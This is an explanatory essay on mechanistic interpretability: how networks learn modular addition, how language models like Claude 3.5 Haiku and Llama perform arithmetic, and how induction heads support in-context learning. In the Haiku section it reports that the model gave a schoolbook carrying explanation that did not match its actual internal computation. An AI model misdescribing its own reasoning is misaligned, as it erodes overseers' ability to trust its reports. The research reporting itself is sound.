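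This is one of the purest known cases of induction during training. Training on less than a third of an addition table produced a rule for the whole table. The trained network then applies that rule, which is closer to deduction. It passes the tests for representation and causation, and it gives correct answers for pairs left out of training. The off-distribution test hardly applies, because the network has no input symbol for any number above 112.

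### Clock, pizza and the Chinese remainder theorem

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named Nanda's procedure the "clock" and reported that similar networks trained modulo 59 combined the two points by a different procedure, the "pizza".

The pizza procedure averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both add up to 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line through 3 and 9. So does the midpoint of 8 and 10, which add up to 18, or 6 o'clock. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on. This is easier for a network than the clock procedure, which has to multiply its inputs.

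The drawback is that the midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. The pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor, |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/59)|, that shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

Networks get around this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't opposite at another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

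Zhong and colleagues found that networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those with fixed, uniform attention tended to learn the pizza, with sharp transitions in between. But Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed networks that Zhong's team had published and concluded, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". When they studied all the neurons with a given frequency as a group, they found that more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs lay in a flat disc, in the supposed clock network as well as the pizza network. Adding two points on a circle produces this shape.

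Largely the same team gives a broader account in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025). They argue that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

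This can't work exactly when the modulus is 59 or 113, because both are prime and can't be split into smaller factors. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use approximate groups instead. Each neuron has a frequency and is active for answers that are close together on that frequency's circle, most strongly for those in the middle. Each frequency narrows the possible answers, and the right answer is the one that fits every frequency.

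The team proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log *n* is enough to separate the right answer clearly from the others. When they trained networks with one to four layers on many different moduli, the number of frequencies grew at about that rate, except in networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of the inputs. Those networks learned all of the roughly *n*/2 possible frequencies. The team doesn't know why adding a layer changes this.

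The dispute over the clock affects how we describe the first steps of the calculation, but not the evidence that the outputs depend on a few waves that peak at the correct sum. In the approximate account, though, no single frequency gives a dependable answer, and the "exact rule" works because the rough answers from several frequencies agree on only one number.

Other work suggests that the rule isn't limited to addition or to transformers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the dense mix of frequencies earlier researchers found in networks that learned modular multiplication came from analyzing the networks with the wrong mathematical tool. Those researchers had taken the mix for a different and less interpretable algorithm.

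Multiplication turns into addition of exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network again had a few clean frequencies when analysed in terms of those exponents. This supports the view that some networks that look messy are running programs nobody has learned to read. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to draw the answer.

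### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Language models can't rely on circles alone, because ordinary sums keep growing instead of wrapping around. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" has two main paths.

One path estimates the sum. Features for "add something near 57" lead to one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", and then to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path computes the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

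The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Many people have memorised the same table, but when they add on paper, they use it column by column and carry a 1 when a column's sum exceeds 9. In Haiku's graph, the estimate of the sum's size takes the place of carrying.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation was wrong, because a graph for the 95 in this conversation showed the same features as before. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations written by people, but developed its own method of doing arithmetic without such guidance. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match the method, and a model's written reasoning can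 also misdescribe its computation in other settings.

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in other texts. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes had started at minute 6 and the next number was the minute it ended. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active just before the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36.

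In the citation example, the team suppressed Haiku's 6-and-9 feature and activated one for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that the operation works across different content, since a citation doesn't look like a sum. The team did not find out how Haiku detects that addition is needed.

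### A bag of heuristics

The patchwork view of arithmetic predates this graph. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J add, subtract, multiply and divide. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or pure memorisation.

They began by patching one component at a time, for example replacing its activations on "226 − 68 =" with those from "21 + 17 =". In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads mattered because they copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. Most of the computation happened at that position, in the MLP layers of the second half of the network. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to get most answers right.

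Many of these neurons were active according to a recognisable rule. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and others for an even first number or an answer that left a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron slightly raised the scores of some answers or passed on information that later neurons could use. For 226 − 68, many neurons each give 158 a small boost, and no single neuron picks it out. The team's automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule.

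The team then switched off neurons to see whether the rules mattered. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covered by 29% on average, from an initial 95%. Accuracy fell less on problems outside the rule. Switching off neurons from several rules that all applied to one problem did much more damage than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

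When the model got a problem wrong, it had more applicable neurons on average than when it got one right, but they gave the correct answer slightly less total support. So a bag of heuristics can have a rule for every case and still fail, because the combined boosts may not favor the correct answer.

### Helices and digit circuits

Within a year, two other teams had described similar models as much more orderly. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a generalised helix. The helix combines a line that tracks the number's size with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps.

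To test whether GPT-J used the helix, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with the point on the fitted helix for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete original activation and 3.09 for a polynomial curve of equal flexibility. A helix fitted to numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

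After the equals sign, the activations matched a helix for *a* + *b*, and patching in that helix also pushed the model towards the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that attention heads bring together the helices for *a* and *b*, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for the sum, and later layers read off the answer. They call this the clock algorithm.

The experiments give stronger evidence for the representation than for the algorithm. They show that GPT-J stores the numbers and their sum as helices and uses them, but a collection of heuristics could also produce a helix for the sum. GPT-J got only 80.5% of these problems right, so its method, whatever it is, is much less accurate than the small networks' rule. The helix also explained some other tasks less well, such as multiplying by 1.5.

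Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. They identified neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then replaced those neurons' activations with ones from another problem. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying only the units group's activations from the second problem into the first should change the answer to 573.

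Swapping the units group worked for 51% of the additions in Llama 3 8B, compared with 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates in the larger Llama 3 70B were about half as high. In the 8B model, swapping the units group lowered the probability of the original answer by about 79 percentage points. Only 31 of those points went to the intended answer, and about 30 went to numbers that weren't a mixture of the two sums.

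### Whether the accounts conflict

In all of these accounts, attention brings the numbers to the last position, and the MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network produce the answer.

Some of the disagreement comes from describing the same thing in different terms. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic. Its activity also repeats every ten numbers, so it is part of a circle of period 10 and belongs in the units group. Haiku's two paths also look much like a helix, with the line and the long circle giving the rough size and the short circles giving the last digit. Nobody has shown that Haiku has a helix, but I would expect this graph from a model that had one.

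The findings still conflict on the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues report that the model handles the columns separately, while Haiku's graph has no separate path for the tens. The choice of problems may explain part of this conflict. Baeumel's main experiments left out every sum with a carry, and without carries the tens digit depends only on the tens column. The team reports that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but a model that treated the columns independently would answer 36 + 59 with 85 instead of 95.

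Language models also appear to share a way of representing numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found the same 63 dominant frequencies in all of them. Making the waves inside a model more regular could reduce its arithmetic errors.

Gemma4-12B, a newer model, fits the trigonometric account less well. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) searched it for a small set of directions that control its answers to sums and differences. Swapping the activations along 22 directions usually made the model write the answer to a different problem. The 11 most wave-like of these recovered only 23% of that effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. So the helix may describe some models much better than others.

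Gemma4-12B writes numbers one digit at a time, so Juan and colleagues could check whether it had the whole answer before it started writing. Some of the 22 directions had almost no influence on the next digit. When the team used these directions to change one number to another with the same first digit, such as 57 to 52, the model still wrote the 5. In 77.6% of cases it then wrote the second digit of the new number. The model had therefore computed both digits in advance, which the accounts based on single-token answers could not show.

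### The errors that remain

All these experiments used short numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model that added them without running code. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the types of error are still some evidence of how the models add.

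Two types of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few digits. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and otherwise has a shorter group left over. Such errors come from misreading the input, so a model could make them even if its rule for adding were perfect.

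The other type, the close carry error, is better evidence about the rule. It occurs when a column adds up to 9 and the model carries a 1, as in 23 + 16 = 49, or when a column adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry, as in 23 + 17 = 30. Someone following the school method has no more trouble with 10 than with 15, but a model that estimates whether the digits to the right are big enough to cause a carry should err most often when their sum is close to 10. Close carry errors therefore fit a rough-size path like Haiku's, although Bie and colleagues didn't look inside the models.

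The close carry errors also looked independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, a 1% error rate gives about an 82% chance of getting a sum with 20 close carries right. So a procedure that is nearly perfect on short sums becomes unreliable on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition.

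### Why the small networks learned a cleaner rule

The small networks and the language models differ in several ways, so these studies can't isolate the cause. The task is one likely factor. Modular addition wraps around, and there are only 12,769 problems to cover. In ordinary addition, the last digit wraps around but the total doesn't, so a model also has to track the total's size. It must handle numbers of any length too, and these may be split into awkward tokens.

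The small network was also under much more pressure to find a general rule. Over 8,000 passes, it built a rule that made no visible difference to its accuracy. The task left nothing else to learn, and weight decay penalised the memorised answers. A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else in its training text, and each rule of thumb lowers the loss a little.

Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during training and found that heuristics already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance at the earliest point where it could do arithmetic well. More of the final model's heuristics appeared as training went on. They found no sign of an earlier mechanism that the heuristics had replaced, or of a later clean-up like the one in grokking. They suggest that models may settle too early on simple strategies, but don't know whether stronger regularisation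 would help.

A language model also uses the same parts for many purposes. In the small network, most neurons could specialise in one frequency because the network had no other task. In Haiku, the features for adding 4 and 5 normally push the model towards writing "9". But in the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the 9 is only an intermediate result, so writing it would be a mistake. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, other features, which respond to the form of the expression, steer the model towards 27 instead. A part used in sums, citations and computer code can't be fitted as closely to any one of them, but that reuse also lets Haiku add where there is no plus sign.

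## Induction heads: continuing a repeated sequence

Suppose a story introduces someone called Mira Voskuil, and the word "Mira" appears again a page later. "Voskuil" is a good guess for the next word, but if the author made the name up, a model can get it only from the prompt. Language models make such guesses with a pair of attention heads, the second of which is called the induction head. Researchers at Anthropic first described the pair in 2021. *Position* (2026) calls induction heads arguably the best-studied mechanism in large language models.

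### Finding the earlier match

The circuit completes a sequence of the form A B ... A with B. To do so, it must find the earlier B, but attention selects positions by what they hold, and nothing in the token B shows that an A came before it. Two heads in different layers solve this problem together:

1. The previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and adds a record of that token to the residual stream. The position of B now also holds the information "after A".
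2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A gives a high attention score to any earlier position that holds "after A".
3. It copies the token at that position, which makes B more likely as the next token.

Here is how the circuit handles the invented words "dax wug fep dax wug", if each word is one token.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Induction head attends to | Token it promotes |
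|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax | nothing | no match | none |
| 2 | wug | after dax | no match | none |
| 3 | fep | after wug | no match | none |
| 4 | dax | after fep | position 2 | wug |
| 5 | wug | after dax | position 3 | fep |

Feucht, Todd and colleagues note in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) that when there is no match, attention can "rest" on an unimportant token, such as the marker at the start of the prompt.

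Researchers find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row and measuring how much each head, during the repeat, attends to the token that came after the current one the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a version in GPT-2 in which the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the token immediately after that position.

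### The 2022 hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning usually means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. The team measured it more broadly, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which counts any benefit from having read more of the text.

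*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower their loss was late in a text than near the start. In models with more than one layer, this difference was below 0.15 nats until the model had seen roughly 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about *e*^0.4 ≈ 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was the first 1–2% of training.

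On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model was much better after the transition at finishing the name "Dursleys", which appears several times. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

The evidence that induction heads caused the gain was strongest for small models. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing them also greatly reduced it in small models with MLP layers, but the team called this only suggestive, since interactions between attention and MLP layers could also produce in-context learning. The team had no removal experiments for its large models. The case there rested mainly on timing, and something else could have caused both the induction heads and the gain. For example, the models might have been learning to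 combine layers in general, which would make many mechanisms possible at once.

The researchers also changed the architecture so that a one-layer transformer could form induction heads. An ordinary one can't, because it has no earlier layer to add information about the previous token to each position. In the modified version, each head could mix a position's key, the vector that attention compares with the current position, with the key of the position before. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that induction heads are enough to produce the early jump, though large models may add other mechanisms later.

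Researchers have since removed induction heads from larger models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after recalling one item from a list, would go on to the next. Removing 50 of the model's induction heads lowered the probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. This confirms that induction heads help the model repeat a sequence, a much narrower claim than the 2022 hypothesis.

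### Why the change is sudden

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced the jump in a two-layer transformer. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels were random in every prompt, so memorising them did not help. At first the network guessed between the two labels in the prompt, but then its accuracy rose abruptly from 50% to 99.99%.

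To find the cause, the team fixed parts of the circuit in their finished state from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching it to the current one, and copying the label. The network learned to match or to copy without the long plateau when the other two parts were already in place.

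A simple calculation shows why three gradual processes can produce a jump. Suppose the strengths of the parts are *a*, *b* and *c*, the circuit's output is *abc*, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then changes *a* in proportion to (1 − *abc*)*bc*. If all three strengths are 0.1, *a* grows at roughly a hundredth of the speed it would have if *b* and *c* were already 1. Each part does little without the others, so all three grow slowly at first, but any growth in one speeds up the other two.

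The three parts also explain some differences in timing. Using more kinds of character delayed the matching part but not the copying part, while using more labels delayed the copying part but not the matching part.

In language models, the timing depends on the data and the training setup. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) found that previous-token heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens in four sizes of Pythia model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used batch size and context length to predict when induction heads would form, whatever the size of the model. Whether they formed depended strongly on how often word pairs recurred in the training data and how reliably the second word followed the first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context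 Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a simplified transformer, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the context length.

### Redundant heads

Singh and colleagues' network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them behaved to some extent like induction heads. The network got about 98% of the prompts right with only the strongest head switched on, and about the same with only the other seven. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference, so an ordinary ablation would have suggested they did nothing.

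The network doesn't need so many heads. When the team allowed it only one second-layer head throughout training, it still learned the task, but more slowly. The earlier layer also had redundancy, since three previous-token heads each supported several induction heads.

Here a single head could handle nearly every prompt, and the others reinforced the same answers. This differs from the fracturing that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which separate components handle different contents.

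### Copying words and copying meanings

Feucht and colleagues distinguish two kinds of induction heads in language models: token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. A model that reads "waxwing" as "w", "ax" and "wing" can repeat it token by token. But it can't translate *pommes de terre* into "potatoes" that way, because the tokens in the two languages don't correspond.

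To find concept heads, the team looked at the position just before a repeated word and patched in each head's output from a prompt where the word had already appeared. If this raised the probability of the word's second token, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. These heads tended to attend to the end of the earlier word, where models usually store its meaning.

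The researchers then removed each kind of head separately from Llama-2-7b. Without the concept heads, the model was worse at translating words and giving synonyms or antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token heads, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either kind of head can do this. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

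With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences that it should have copied word for word. When asked to copy a Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line equivalent.

The concept heads also seem to carry meaning independently of language. The team took the heads' outputs from a prompt for translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child".

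Olsson and colleagues had already seen some induction heads match by similarity. They gave a 13-billion-parameter model lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The label depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category, although it also scored highly at copying random tokens.

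### How much in-context learning depends on copying

The 2022 hypothesis looks weaker when researchers measure in-context learning by task accuracy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) gave 12 models ten examples of a task, such as finding antonyms, and then a new case. It compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate.

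Some heads do both jobs to a degree, so the researchers removed the top heads of each kind except those that also ranked highly as the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. But on Olsson's measure, induction heads usually mattered more than function-vector heads. The two teams measured different things, so their results are mostly compatible.

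*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing induction heads hurt performance on tasks learned from examples. Yin and Steinhardt argue that such results came largely from the heads that do both jobs. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division of labour in three more models, although in two of them induction heads also contributed more to task accuracy.

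Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but never saw the reverse. Copying might therefore be a stage models must go through before they can learn more abstract tasks. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model with a weaker training signal for copying. They excluded from the loss every token the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier match. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text.

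The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random had almost no such effect in a shorter run. But the model still learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Its average accuracy across 34 tasks was 19.5%, against 20.6% for the normal model. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the normal model.

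So the sudden rise of copying isn't a necessary stage for these tasks. But weak induction heads still formed, so the experiment can't show that a model could do without them entirely.

### Promoting induction heads in training

Sabry and Belz (2025) did the opposite experiment in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They added copying exercises to the training text to test whether models would then rely more on induction heads. Each exercise was a random sequence of 20 tokens, followed by a space and the same sequence again. The probability that an exercise preceded a natural text fell steadily from 50% at the start of training to zero at the end.

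The researchers trained four versions of each model size (0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters). They trained one on natural text alone and the other three on natural text plus these exercises, exercises that repeated the sequence backwards, or a mixture of both. All four versions of a given size had the same amount of computation, so the exercises replaced some of the natural text.

At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers. On standard benchmarks, the best version with exercises was always within 0.3 points of the natural-text model. On 19 simple tasks, each taught with ten examples, the versions performed similarly at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly best at a billion parameters. The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Even the backward exercises produced almost no heads that copied in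 reverse.

Sabry and Belz then removed either the top 2% of induction heads in each layer or the same number of randomly chosen heads, and measured the relative change in accuracy on the 19 tasks.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | Forward exercises: induction heads removed | Forward exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
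| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing induction heads damaged the natural-text models most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text produces a few heads that the model depends on, while the exercises produce more redundant ones.

The results support this only loosely. Removing random heads improved the smallest natural-text model by 17%, so the measurements are probably noisy. After subtracting the effect of removing random heads, the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on forward exercises depended more on its induction heads than the natural-text model did (14.1 points versus 10.4). At a billion parameters, the natural-text model also had more heads with some induction behaviour than the exercise-trained model (12 versus 6), so it is unclear whether the exercises promoted such heads at that size. It is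 safer to conclude that making induction heads appear earlier did not reliably improve in-context learning.

### Whether the circuit performs induction

Olsson and colleagues chose the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, and I think the analogy is fair. The circuit uses the fact that "wug" followed "dax" earlier to predict that it will do so again. This is an inference from an observed case to the next one, made at run time from evidence in the prompt. Like any induction, it can be wrong, as in the Mrs Potter example.

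The circuit can also roughly reflect how often each continuation has appeared. If "wug" followed "dax" three times and "fep" followed it once, a head that attends equally to all four matches gets three-quarters of its copied signal from "wug".

But this is a very limited kind of induction. The circuit doesn't need to form a general rule about "dax", and the basic mechanism doesn't check whether one case is enough evidence. It also relies on the assumption that text tends to repeat itself. The network acquires that assumption in training, and Aoyama and colleagues' results suggest that this happens when expecting repetition helps predict the training data.

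The circuit does well on the four tests for an inferential mechanism. It represents the evidence by storing "after dax" at the position of "wug", and the conclusion by raising the score for "wug". The causal evidence is strong for copying, since removing the heads greatly reduces copying and patching their outputs can change what a model copies.

The operation also works on arbitrary content. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, point out that consistently relabeling the tokens doesn't change the rule, so the same mechanism can complete *a b ... a* and *u v ... u*. Singh and colleagues' network also succeeded with characters it had never seen in training.

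Induction heads also work off-distribution, since they can repeat random strings of tokens that would hardly ever occur in ordinary text. They predict correctly only when the later part of a prompt follows the same patterns as the earlier part. If a prompt lists "dax wug" ten times and then switches to "dax fep", the circuit will wrongly favour "wug" after the last "dax", and a person who had seen only that list would probably make the same mistake.

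## Learning a hidden function from examples in the prompt

An induction head predicts that whatever followed a token before will follow it again. Other inductions depend on something that never appears in the evidence. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads three times and tails once has to estimate the coin's bias to say how likely heads is on the next flip.

To study this kind of induction, researchers train a transformer to predict the next item in a huge number of sequences, each produced by its own hidden rule. The rule may be a biased coin, a linear function or a Markov chain, which is a process where the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the symbol before it. If every sequence has a new rule, the network can't memorize the answers, but it can learn a method for working them out. Because the researchers wrote the program that generates the data, they can also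 calculate what an ideal learner would predict at every step.

### What an ideal learner predicts

Suppose heads comes next in a fraction *f* of the training sequences that begin heads, heads, heads, tails. A network that gives heads a probability of *q* after this opening has an average loss of −*f* log *q* − (1 − *f*) log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* = *f*. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give the general proof. The lowest possible loss belongs to the predictor

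P(next item | examples) = Σ P(next item | rule) × P(rule | examples),

summed over all possible rules. By Bayes' rule, P(rule | examples) is proportional to how common the rule is in training (its prior probability) times the probability it gave to the examples. This is a weighted vote like Solomonoff's, but over a much shorter list of hypotheses. Induction therefore has an exact right answer on these tasks, which depends on the rules the learner considers possible.

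Suppose a learner assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely, and then sees heads, heads, heads, tails. An 80% coin would produce this sequence with probability 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.1024, and a 20% coin with probability 0.2³ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The probability that the coin is the 80% one is therefore 0.1024/(0.1024 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.94, so the learner predicts heads on the next flip with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76. A learner with a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, predicts (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

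More evidence can make the two learners' predictions differ more. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the first learner is almost certain that it has the 80% coin and predicts 0.80, while the second predicts 61/102 ≈ 0.60. Researchers can give a trained network such a sequence and tell from its prediction which hypotheses it allows for, but not how it computed the prediction, because a network can compute 4/6 just by counting heads and flips, without weighing one bias against another.

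### How close small transformers come

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters on sequences that each paired 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one. After 15 pairs, five outputs remain, so an ideal learner gives each a probability of 1/5. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible pairings, and training used 100,000 of them. On inputs it had not yet seen in a sequence, the network's probabilities differed from the ideal ones by an average of 0.0008 nats.

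This task is easier than the number of pairings suggests, since a network can reach the ideal answer by excluding the outputs it has already seen. In a more demanding task, each sequence began with a description of a randomly generated machine, and the network had to track the machine's hidden state from its noisy outputs. A similar transformer came even closer to the ideal on this task, while networks of comparable size without attention or any other memory missed it by orders of magnitude.

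Markov chains connect these tasks with induction heads. To predict what follows "a", a learner should look back at every earlier "a" and count what came next. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) found that small transformers learn to do this in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they used how often each symbol had appeared in the prompt, and finally they switched rapidly to counting pairs of adjacent symbols. The results suggested that learning the simpler method delayed learning the correct one.

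### Gradient descent in the forward pass

Most of the debate about mechanisms concerns linear regression. Each prompt contains examples (**x**, *y*) generated from its own hidden list of weights **w**, where *y* = **w**·**x**, often with added noise. The network has to predict *y* for a new **x**.

In 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proposed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a transformer learns the hidden function by running gradient descent on the examples as it processes the prompt. The network adjusts a small implicit model in its activations, while its own weights stay fixed.

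When each input is a single number, the hidden rule is a slope. Starting from a slope of zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error gives a slope of η times the average of *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ, where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input *x* is then (η/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*), where *N* is the number of examples. An attention head can compute this sum by using *x*ᵢ*x* as the attention score and *y*ᵢ as the information it copies. The match is exact only for linear attention, which skips the step that turns scores into weights that add up to one.

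Suppose the true slope is 2 and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The average of *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ is 5, so a step size of 0.4 gives the right slope. But if both examples are (1, 2), the average is 2 and the same step size gives a slope of only 0.8. So a single step with a fixed size can be right on average but wrong on many prompts.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention and compared it with this construction. After a correction for scale, the trained weights nearly matched the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets of weights worked just as well. When the inputs were larger than any in training, the trained layer's errors grew in the same way as those of gradient descent. This evidence for a mechanism is unusually strong because it comes from the weights as well as the outputs.

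It is also evidence about a very simple network. Trained networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which speeds up learning. The main experiments used noiseless data and put each *x* and its *y* into one token. When a two-layer network received *x* and *y* as separate tokens, its first layer appeared to learn to join them, much as a previous-token head would, and the network then matched one gradient step.

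### Solving for the answer directly

Gradient descent approaches the best-fitting line in steps, but a formula can find it at once. With one input, ridge regression estimates the slope as Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / (Σ*x*ᵢ² + λ), where λ pulls the estimate towards zero. With λ = 0.25, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) give a slope of 10/5.25 ≈ 1.9. If the hidden slopes and the noise both follow bell curves centred on zero, ridge regression is also the ideal Bayesian answer, with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the slope variance.

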